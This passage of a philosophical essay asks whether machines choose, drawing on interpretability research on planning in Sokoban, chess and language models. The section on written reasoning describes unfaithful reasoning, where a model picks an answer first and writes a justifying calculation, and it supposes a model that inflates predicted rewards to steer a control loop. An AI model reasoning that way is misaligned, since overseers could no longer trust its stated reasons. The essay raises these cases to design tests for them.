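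Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the activations of a network of this kind. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the basis of them. They first trained probes to predict, for each square, from which side the player would next step onto it and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle on its own, and similar probes that saw the board instead of the activations did much worse. The predictions, drawn as arrows, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait for five moves, as one would expect if it was still planning.

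They then tried to change the plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the direction that leads along the long route to the activations at its start. An attempt succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. They tried to redirect the player in 200 levels and a box in another 200. As a control, they added random patterns of about the same size.

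| Layer changed | Player redirected | Random control | Box redirected | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

So the plan that the probes read influences the network's actions. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was less direct. It consisted of examples in which the network replaced a promising route that turned out to be blocked, or changed which box would go to which target.

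Taufeeque and colleagues filled this gap by working out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. They found that 59 of its 96 channels, which are grids of activations laid over the board, represent future movements. A high activation at a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right. When they erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier moves, the solve rate dropped by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 randomly chosen movement channels.

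The network builds a route from both ends. Its connections extend short segments one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked segment and erase it, so that another route can replace it. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activations at the walls to be positive. The network then kept the blocked route and tried to join its two ends through the wall.

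When two routes for a box are both open, they suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this in a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon shut off the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

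This network clearly represents several options. It also predicts effects, at least locally, because its connections encode where a box will be after a push and that a box can't enter a wall. Scoring is the weakest step. Each move reduced the network's reward by 0.1 in training, yet the activations along a route don't reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter route because segments grow at a limited speed, so the shorter route tends to connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues even used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. The activations do reflect whether a route reaches a target or runs into an obstacle. The robot taxi, which met the criterion, did about as much when it took the first route that would arrive on time.

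Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a real mesa-optimiser. That conclusion is reasonable if the explicit objective only has to be "connect the box to a target". It is less clearly right if the objective has to include everything the network favours, since the network favours short routes through the timing of its search and not through any score.

We can't use the standard test with rats on this network, because reward isn't one of its inputs and so we can't show it that a target has become worthless. But we can change what its actions lead to. Bush and colleagues describe levels in which walls appear or disappear during play, which never happened in training. The network revises its routes to match. They also found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a network of a different design. They leave open whether an ordinary network will learn to plan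 in an ordinary environment. Sokoban rewards planning unusually strongly, and a network that maps the board square by square and runs repeatedly before each move is well suited to it.

### Look-ahead that the network overrules

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that works like AlphaZero. Its network plays well even without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that the network can do this partly by looking ahead.

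They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't. In each, the player makes a winning move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, and copied the resulting activations for one square into the network's run on the original board. If the network considers the player's second move before making the first, changing the square where that second move will land should have an unusually large effect on the first. In the tenth layer, changing this square lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to about 13 per cent. Changing the most sensitive unrelated square would on average have reduced it only to about 37 per cent.

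Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting the single number that represents this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, would have cut a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) identified more parts of the network involved in the look-ahead.

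The experiments followed only the winning line, so they don't show whether the network works out what would follow from the moves it rejects. It gives every legal move a probability, but it could do that by looking ahead along one promising line and scoring the other moves without looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were hard to solve by rules of thumb, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

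Later work on the same network casts doubt on the last step of the criterion. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, checked which move the network would make if its remaining layers did nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using the same selection rules for both groups, they collected 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

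The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. The square of the player's second move mattered as before, and cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found made the correct move less likely. But the final layers shifted towards safer play, and in 68 per cent of the puzzles the network made a quiet move instead of the winning one, which was usually a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

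In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it proposed. This makes it hard to believe that caution is part of its scoring, as it is for a person who sees a brilliant sacrifice but doesn't trust it. However, the network produces these estimates only when it is run again on the position after each move, which is what the engine's search does. With enough search, the full engine solved the forgotten puzzles too.

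So the full engine compares positions and acts on the comparison. The network alone computes some of what a comparison would need. This computation influences its move, but a learned preference for safe moves can outweigh it. The network is a little like the altered robot that scored both doors and then drove left anyway, except that the robot's scores had no influence on what it did.

### Planning a rhyme

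A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that a language model can consider words beyond the next one. As Hanna and Ameisen describe the result, the model Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before writing the second line, it had an active representation of "rabbit". When the researchers changed this representation, the model ended the line with a different word and also wrote a different lead-up to it.

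The changed lead-up matters because a writer who remembers only the sound "-abbit" can improvise until the line is nearly over and then look for a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen therefore count something as a plan only if a representation of the later word causes the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning).

Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate "accountant" to get "an" right. Only the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest whose internals they examined, reliably did. The smallest models always wrote "a". When the choice was between "is" and "are", some medium-sized models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". The models that succeeded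 had internal features for the coming word, which is planning, but only one word ahead. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and making them five times stronger in models that had failed made "an" much more likely.

Rhyming was harder for the models. Even without interference, the larger ones rhymed only about 60 per cent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, these models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases. But the lines written under the changed features didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original lines did. The models seemed to write most of the line with little planning, detect that it was about to end, and then retrieve the sound they needed from the first line.

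*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared three families of models, and its results show why probes aren't enough. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could read information about the second line's rhyme. Ma and Rui then took pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one into the other. The table gives the share of 100 continuations that switched to the other rhyme.

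| Model | Activations replaced at the rhyme word | Activations replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma used the information the probe had found at the line break. The other two models went back to the rhyme word when they needed it. In Gemma, five small components carried most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, and Ma and Rui caution that an implanted rhyme might have effects that a naturally formed one doesn't. They also measured only whether the rhyme changed, not whether the model wrote a line that led up to it.

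Size alone doesn't explain these differences, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma. Within a family, though, larger models tend to plan more. *What's the plan?* (2026) found signs of planning in even the smallest models it tested, and stronger signs in larger models and in those with instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training on text does little to encourage planning. If a model predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies the correct "an", so the mistake doesn't affect the model's later predictions. When a model learns by reinforcement from its own writing, its mistakes stay in the text it has to continue.

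A language model that plans a word in advance meets our criterion only if it represents at least two possible endings, works out how well a line could lead up to each, and continues with one because it came out better. The rhyme experiments show that some models represent a goal that affects what they write, but not that they picked the goal by comparing where the alternatives would lead. The Sokoban network provides better evidence of weighing options, although it is much smaller and can only play Sokoban.

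### Does the written comparison cause the action?

A language model can also plan in the text it writes. Suppose such a model controls our robot and writes, "Left: 0.5 × 10 = 5. Right: 4. So I should go left." It then sends "go left" to the motors. The text contains two options, a prediction, two scores and a selection. But the model may have selected the left door before writing anything, then written a calculation that supports that choice.

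Hanna and Ameisen mention cases from Lindsey and colleagues in which the model was already planning for a particular answer while it wrote out the reasoning that was supposed to lead to it. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful. Kimi's answers about decision theory are another reason not to accept a model's account of its choices without checking it.

We can test written reasoning much as we test activations. We stop the model after it has written its scores, change "0.5 × 10 = 5" to "0.3 × 10 = 3", and let it continue. If it still goes left, the written scores don't affect its choice. If it now goes right, they can determine what it does.

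That doesn't yet establish that the scores came from an honest comparison. An earlier leaning towards the left door might normally cause both the calculation and the action, and the edit would have broken this link. So a second test should leave the text alone and change something that could affect the leaning. The experimenter might tell the model that the latch works three times in ten, so that left is worth 3, and mention that the robot's owner is fond of the left door. A model that compares the doors by their rewards writes 3 and 4 and goes right. If it writes 3 and 4 but goes left, the scores don't control the action. If it finds an excuse to raise the 3 to 5, they control it only because the model has adjusted them to fit. (If it openly adds something for pleasing the owner, it may simply have scored a different outcome.)

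A third possibility is to remove the reasoning altogether and ask for an immediate answer. If the model goes to the same door, it didn't need the text, though it may still have used it. A failure is more informative, because a model that can solve a problem only when it writes down intermediate steps is probably using those steps. Models like those Hanna and Ameisen studied probably need written steps for long comparisons, since those models rarely planned several words ahead without writing the plan down. Larger models may be able to do more in their activations, so the same text would be weaker evidence about them.

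Reasoning may influence a model's action without determining it. Sandmann and colleagues cite earlier studies of language models in which the middle layers contained the right answer, but later layers replaced it because of false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user. A model could similarly write a sound comparison and then act against it, as the chess network went against its own look-ahead. The edits described above would also reveal this, provided the experimenter checks the action as well as the last line of the reasoning.

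### A language model in a maximising loop

A programmer can also take the comparison out of the model's hands. Suppose we train a language model on many records of robots at our doors, each listing the situation, the action, what happened next and the total reward. We then put it into a short program:

```
for each option in options:
    score[option] = reward the model predicts after reading the record so far and the option
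perform(the option with the highest score)
```

Whatever happens inside the model, this program always takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Because the model treats the action as evidence about the reward, the program follows EDT. So even if language models only predict text, it takes very little code to turn one into a system that maximises predicted utility.

The predictions can mislead the program if the robots in the records could see something that our robot can't. Suppose that the left door opens three times in ten, and that the robots in the records could see whether it was open. They went left when it was open and right otherwise, so every trip to the left earned 10 and every trip to the right earned 4. The model learns these numbers, and the program sends our robot left. But our robot can't see whether the door is open, so going left is worth only 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 ×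 0 = 3 to it.

The programmer can correct this by keeping the chance of an open door at 0.3 whichever action the program considers, as Pearl's method would. The programmer then also needs to know what happens when a robot goes left and finds the door shut, which never occurs in the records. The mistake isn't really an argument against EDT, because a careful EDT agent would know that it can't see the latch and that its own decision to go left is therefore no sign of an open door.

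Some systems skip the comparison step. The programmer writes a high total reward at the start of the record and has the model predict the next action. This takes only one prediction, but it can pick the wrong action even when the model is accurate. Suppose the left door opens half the time and room B is worth 6. Going right is better because it earns 6 on average, while going left earns 5. But the robot went left in every record with a reward of 10, so a model given a reward of 10 predicts left. It picks the action that best fits a lucky outcome instead of the one with the best average. Any comparison of the doors would have to happen inside the model.

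The version with the loop does compare the options, but whether it meets our criterion depends on what the model predicts. If the model returns only a number for each door, it may be doing no more than a Q-learner does. If it first predicts that the left door leads to room A, and then predicts the reward from that, it is scoring an outcome. If we then add to the record that room A has burned down, the score for going left should fall at once.

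In that case, the loop and the model together choose. The model predicts what would follow from each action but doesn't select one, and its predictions would be the same if the program performed the option with the lowest score. The loop selects the highest number without any information about what the numbers represent. This division of work resembles the one between the airport scheduler and its human controller.

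The model itself would be choosing if it adjusted its predictions based on how the loop would use them. For example, it might overstate the reward for going left because it had predicted that doing so would send the robot left, and had scored that outcome above the alternative. Its options would then be the numbers it could output. An experimenter would have to look inside the model for this comparison of outcomes, because the loop's code would be the same with or without it.

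In many systems built on language models, the model itself lists the options, predicts their effects and names the best one, and the surrounding program only carries out that action. The program contributes no more to the choice than the wires to the robot's motors do. Only the model together with the text it has written could be choosing, and only if its comparison of the options passes the tests for written reasoning.

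## Does choosing take more than scoring options, or less?

Even if a language model passed every test in the last section, and so met the choice criterion, many philosophers would deny that it chooses, for instance because it isn't conscious or because its goals came from its trainers. A woman who walks home by her usual route compares no options on the way, yet her friends might well say that she chose to walk. So the choice criterion may include machines that only calculate and leave out much of what people choose.

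### Habits and rules of thumb

People are bad at reporting how they choose. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers said which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position.

If people often find their reasons after choosing, we can't learn how much they compare by asking them. The experiment shows that these shoppers didn't know what influenced their judgement, but they may still have compared the stockings. They could have scored each pair as they looked at it, with a bias towards whichever pair they looked at last.

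Habits are harder to classify. The woman may have compared walking with taking the bus when she moved house and followed the result ever since, like the robot that calculated on Monday. Other habits never involved a comparison. Children, for example, pick up an accent from the people around them, so by our criterion they don't choose it. That seems right, which suggests that the criterion isn't flawed just because it excludes some human behaviour.

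Someone who follows a rule of thumb may or may not be predicting an outcome. Suppose a tourist joins the longest queue on a street of restaurants. She may be using the length of the queue to predict good food, or she may just follow queues. If she learns that everyone is queuing for concert tickets, which she doesn't want, she will leave if she was predicting good food and stay if she just follows queues.

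### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, pointed out in the 1950s that people usually search until they find an option that is good enough, rather than searching for the best one. He called this satisficing. Suppose our robot rolls down a corridor of doors. At each door it predicts what the room is worth, and it enters the first room worth at least 6. It passes a room worth 3 and enters one worth 7, without evaluating the next room, which is worth 9.

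The robot taxi that took the first route to arrive on time still counted as choosing the best, because it cared only about being on time. That answer isn't available here, since this robot would rather have the 9. We could say instead that at every door it chooses between entering and moving on. If the rooms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, a robot that could have a room worth r gains on average

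(10 − r)/10 × (10 − r)/2 = (10 − r)²/20

by looking behind one more door, which is the chance that the next room is better times the average improvement if it is. For r = 6 this comes to 0.8. So if each look uses 0.8 units of battery, entering the first room worth at least 6 is what expected utility theory recommends.

But Simon's satisficers don't make this calculation, and usually couldn't, because they don't know what the remaining rooms might hold. They start with a standard, lower it if nothing meets it, and raise it if good options are common. A robot that works this way never scores the option of moving on. It still seems to choose, because it predicted what it would find in the room and would have moved on if it had predicted a 2.

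This robot would count as choosing under a looser criterion, which requires a system to represent at least two things it could do, predict the effects of at least one, and do what it does because of that prediction. A robot that scores the doors 5 and 4 and then goes left with a probability of only 0.73 would also meet this criterion, but one that simulates both doors and tosses a fair coin would not. Under this criterion, a system can therefore choose without acting on the best score, though it must act on the best score to carry out expected utility theory.

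### Picking

Sometimes no option is best. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser discussed cases like taking one of several identical tins of soup from a shelf. The shopper has no reason to prefer any tin, but she takes one anyway. They called this picking, and reserved "choosing" for selections that rest on a preference.

The same act can involve both choosing and picking. Suppose our robot scores the left and right doors 5 each and a third door 3, and its program breaks ties by taking whichever door is listed first. The robot chose one of the two better doors because they scored higher than the third, but it picked the left one only because it came before the right one on the list.

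### The feeding leech

Biologists use "decision" more broadly. A leech bends its body when touched lightly and crawls or swims away when touched harder. While it is sucking blood, it ignores even a strong touch. Its host keeps brushing against plants, and a leech that let go each time would not get a full meal. The leech seems to weigh the meal against the danger.

The neuroscientists Quentin Gaudry and William Kristan reported in 2009 that feeding releases serotonin in a leech, which stops its touch-sensitive neurons from passing on their signal. They called this a decision. But if the signal never gets through, nothing in the leech compares feeding with swimming away. The leech follows the rule "while feeding, ignore touch", and natural selection explains why the rule is a good one.

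Carolina Rezaval's laboratory found a more gradual version in fruit flies. Early in courtship, a looming shadow makes a male stop courting, but as he gets closer to mating, dopamine increasingly silences the neurons that respond to threats. The circuits for courting and escaping also inhibit each other, much as competing routes do in the network that plays Sokoban. But the network's activations represent where a box would go, while the fly's neurons, as far as these findings show, respond to what is in front of it now.

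Some biologists conclude the opposite, that picking is the better model of a decision. When an animal responds to a reason, one stimulus may simply have suppressed the other. But a tethered fly in featureless surroundings still turns left and right, and nothing outside it determines which way. Studying these turns is a sensible way to learn how a nervous system starts a movement, but it doesn't tell us whether the fly expects turning to have any effect.

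### An open future

Other critics think the criterion is too weak, and they usually reason from the human case. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, notes that philosophers have mostly taken human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. So for each proposed condition, we should ask whether choosing requires it or people merely have it.

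Libertarians about free will hold that a choice is free only if the agent could have done something else given exactly the same past and laws of nature. Otherwise, they argue, events before the agent's birth settled the matter, and it was never up to the agent. The philosopher Robert Kane imagines a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. She is trying to make herself stop and also to make herself go on, and nothing determines which effort succeeds. Whichever does, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

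Critics reply that this is luck. Suppose we could rewind the world a thousand times to the same moment, and she helped in about half of the replays. Since everything about her was the same at that moment each time, nothing about her explains the difference. We could build the same kind of openness into the robot by letting a radioactive atom settle which door it takes when its two scores are close. The robot would have a reason for going through either door, but few libertarians would say that adding the atom made it choose rather than just calculate. They require the agent to control the outcome in some further way, and they disagree about what that is.

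### Free will as a checklist

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps the requirement of alternative possibilities but doesn't think that it conflicts with determinism. He defines free will by three conditions:

- Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has different courses of action open to it.
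- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to its actions.

For the second condition, List argues that whether a system is deterministic depends on how finely we describe it. If we record a robot's battery only as "charged" or "low", batteries at 90 and 30 per cent may both count as charged now, but in an hour the second will count as low. So "charged" can lead to either state, even though each exact percentage leads to only one. Likewise, an agent's beliefs and desires may leave several actions possible, even if the exact state of its circuits doesn't. List thinks possibility at the level of beliefs and desires is what matters, because that is the level at which we explain people's actions.

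A libertarian will answer that the coarse description looks open only because it leaves something out. The calculating robot raises another difficulty, because its scores of 5 and 4 are part of the higher-level description and already determine that it goes left. List would say that it could still have gone right, as he says of himself that he could order an alcoholic drink although his friends can predict that he won't. Similarly, he thinks Martin Luther, who supposedly declared that he could "do no other", could have recanted, but only by giving up his values. This is a natural way to talk, but it relies on the idea that explaining an action as a choice presupposes options, not on the openness of the coarse description.

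Causal control is easier to test. A state makes the difference to an action if the agent wouldn't have acted that way without it, and would have acted the same way with it in other similar circumstances. The calculating robot's higher score for the left door meets both conditions, but the exact pattern of voltages in its memory fails the first, because the robot would have gone left with slightly different voltages too. The altered robot lacks causal control because it drives left whatever scores it computes.

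List nevertheless denies free will to a chess computer that tries every legal move and plays the best. We can also describe the computer as following a fixed rule from each position to the next, and he thinks we shouldn't attribute choice when that description works equally well. But he admits that we may need the program's scoring function to state the rule, in which case the description still includes comparing moves. The rule also doesn't distinguish the searching program from the table copied from it.

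By contrast, List would treat an AI system like a person if it were so complex that explaining it without goals was infeasible in practice. Taken as a definition, this has the odd result that a language model might lose its free will, without changing at all, if researchers learned to trace every step inside it. List suggests a way to avoid this when he says that a good explanation in terms of agency can be evidence that a system has real capacities, rather than being what those capacities consist in.

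According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, the philosopher Frank Martela examined two agents built on language models and concluded that they meet all three of List's conditions for free will. Martela isn't troubled that a language model acts only when someone prompts it, since a hibernating animal is also inactive for long periods. His conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because List deliberately made the conditions undemanding and doesn't think meeting them is enough for moral responsibility.

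### Goals of one's own

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that nothing acts unless it has learned to. Butlin explains this view with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when it sees one. The bird learns to peck when in that state, partly because the state is correlated with red pellets, which taste good. For Dretske, the state now counts as the bird's own thought that a red pellet is there, and this thought governs the pecking.

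The argument for requiring learning is that simpler things would otherwise qualify. A thermostat has a state that occurs when it is cold and turns on the heating, but an engineer made that connection. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer, must also have a state that varies with the season. Neither seems to act on a thought. Dennett objected that it is unclear why the connection has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design.

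Suppose one robot has tried the latch many times and learned what the rooms are worth, and a programmer copies its numbers into a second robot. Both robots make the same comparison and would respond the same way if room A burned down. If "choosing" refers to what happens when a system acts, either both choose or neither does. Their histories are relevant to who deserves the credit, as with Räz's program that learned to guard a line.

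Learning isn't enough for choosing either, since the bird may peck out of habit. We also can't require an agent to have learned all its goals, because people don't learn to dislike pain. Chai and Railton (2025) note in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people still set the final goals of most AI agents, as a passenger does for a driverless taxi, whereas natural agents also revise their final goals. Even so, a taxi that is given its destination can choose the route.

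### Reflection and consciousness

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that free will depends on what we want our desires to be. He compared two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and doesn't want his desire for the drug to determine what he does. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him. Dung similarly suggests that acting for reasons, in the full sense, may require being able to recognise one's reasons as reasons and to approve or reject them.

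But Frankfurt allowed that a wanton can deliberate about how to get what he wants. The calculating robot is a wanton of this kind. It never asks whether it should want to be in room A, but it does work out which door to take. We could add a program that evaluates its desires, but this program would need a standard of its own, and the robot wouldn't have evaluated that. So reflection may be necessary for free will or for being a person, but it comes on top of choosing. (A language model can easily write that it disapproves of one of its motives. Whether the disapproval changes what it does is a question for the tests of written reasoning.)

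Some philosophers argue that choosing requires consciousness because only experience gives a thought a definite content. Without experience, they argue, nothing would make the robot's 5 about the left door, and a system without definite options has nothing to choose between. Those who think causal connections to the latch, the rooms and the motors can fix what the numbers stand for will reject this argument. It may also be true, as one might object, that nothing matters to an unconscious robot, but a utility of 10 can guide its movements whether or not being in room A is good for it.

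List and Dung both define agency without mentioning consciousness. Dung's reason is partly practical. Consciousness is hard to investigate, and if agency depended on it, identifying agents would be just as hard. This is a good reason to keep the two concepts separate, but it doesn't show that anything has agency without consciousness. Dung leaves open whether some forms of agency require experience.

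### Unity of purpose

Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, proposes a condition on many choices taken together. Suppose a robot wants both a tidy hall and a full battery. At nine it gives more weight to tidiness, so it puts its charging cable in a cupboard. At ten it gives more weight to the battery, so it fetches the cable, and at eleven it puts it away again. Each time, it predicts the effects of both actions and takes the one with the higher score. By evening it has run down its battery and achieved nothing.

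If we went by behaviour alone, we would hardly attribute a goal to this robot, because it keeps undoing its own work, even though it contains two intact representations of goals. Shea argues that accounts of agency based on internal representations should therefore also look for mechanisms that keep a system's goals in a fairly stable balance. A person at a buffet, for example, has to weigh food against what friends will think, and can't change which matters more with every plate. The more complicated a system's goals and plans are, the more it needs such mechanisms.

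Shea treats unity as a matter of degree and says that considerable incoherence is normal in people, so it would be too strict to deny that the robot chooses when it puts the cable away. But expected utility theory assumes a single set of utilities, and this robot alternates between two, so the choices it makes over the whole day don't follow the theory.

### Choosing without deciding

Bergstra (2012), in *Decision Taking versus Action Determination*, accepts that machines choose but denies that they normally take decisions. Bergstra uses "action determination" for settling what to do, as when a driver sees a traffic light turn red and must brake or drive on, or a customer whom nobody serves must wait or leave. Taking a decision is rarer and involves producing a piece of information, such as a signed contract for a second-hand car, that leads others to act. Whoever produces it does so in a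 certain role, with explicit intentions and expectations.

By this definition, which Bergstra describes as exotic, animals never take decisions, and software agents "choose without deciding". Our calculating robot sends a signal to its own motors, so it only determines an action. A language model that writes instructions for other programs produces a separate piece of information, but to decide, it would also need a role that gives its instructions authority. The distinction is useful for describing organisations, but it is separate from our question, because action determination can rest on rules of conduct as well as on predicted effects, and an official can decide by signing a form without comparing anything.

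### Agency in several dimensions

Perhaps we should stop looking for a single boundary. Dung describes agency along five dimensions, and a system can be high on some and low on others. The table applies these dimensions to the calculating robot, whose programmer supplied all its numbers.

| Dimension | What raises it | The calculating robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | working out the value of actions from their outcomes | high |
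| Autonomy | starting to act without a prompt, and learning instead of relying on built-in knowledge | low, because it learns nothing |
| Efficacy | changing the physical world without human help | high |
| Planning | looking further ahead, if the system learned how one step helps with later ones | none |
| Intentionality | having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | none |

On this account, one system has more agency than another only if it ranks at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, ranks far above the robot on intentionality but below it on efficacy, so neither has more agency. Chai and Railton use seven dimensions, including learning and the ability to assign expected values to actions. They would call even a sponge larva an agent, as long as we remember how little it can do.

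Profiles like these prevent some pointless arguments. One person may say that the robot is an agent because it pursues a goal, and another may deny it because the robot can't reflect, but the two may agree about every row of the table. Whether the robot chooses still depends on the first row, where Dung distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control, and we have to find out which kind of control a given system has.

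### Facts and words

We can test whether a dispute is about facts or words by describing the system without the word "choose" and seeing whether anyone still disagrees. Everyone can accept that serotonin blocks the feeding leech's sense of touch and still disagree about whether to call the result a decision, so that dispute is about words. So is the dispute over whether a satisficer chooses or merely accepts. But whether the woman compares routes on her way home is a question of fact, as is whether a language model's stated disapproval of a motive affects its behaviour. Consciousness raises both kinds of question. Whether a machine has experiences, and whether some kinds of comparison require them, are questions of fact, though hard to answer. If a machine compared its options without experiencing anything, we could still disagree about whether to call that choosing.

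The dispute over an open future is about blame as well as physics and words. A libertarian and List could agree on the laws of nature and on everything that happens in an agent's brain, and still disagree about whether the agent deserves blame. The demand for a learning history is also partly about who should get the credit. List points out that judges already separate a premeditated crime from harm done by a sleepwalker without asking whether physics is deterministic. That shows which distinction the courts need, but a libertarian can reply that the courts may be punishing people unfairly.

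How to define "choosing" is partly a factual question, because some words pick out things that go together. Chai and Railton think that their seven capacities form a "functional kind", since a system that has them all can use them together to pursue a goal as circumstances change. One participant in the discussion of a forum post, *Agency is not a natural kind*, lists ethical, financial and psychological senses of "agent" and sees no single concept behind them. If predicting effects, learning, planning and keeping one's goals consistent nearly always occurred together, it would matter little which of them we used to define choosing. They may often occur together in animals, but engineers can build them separately. A traditional chess program, for example, searches many moves ahead without learning anything.
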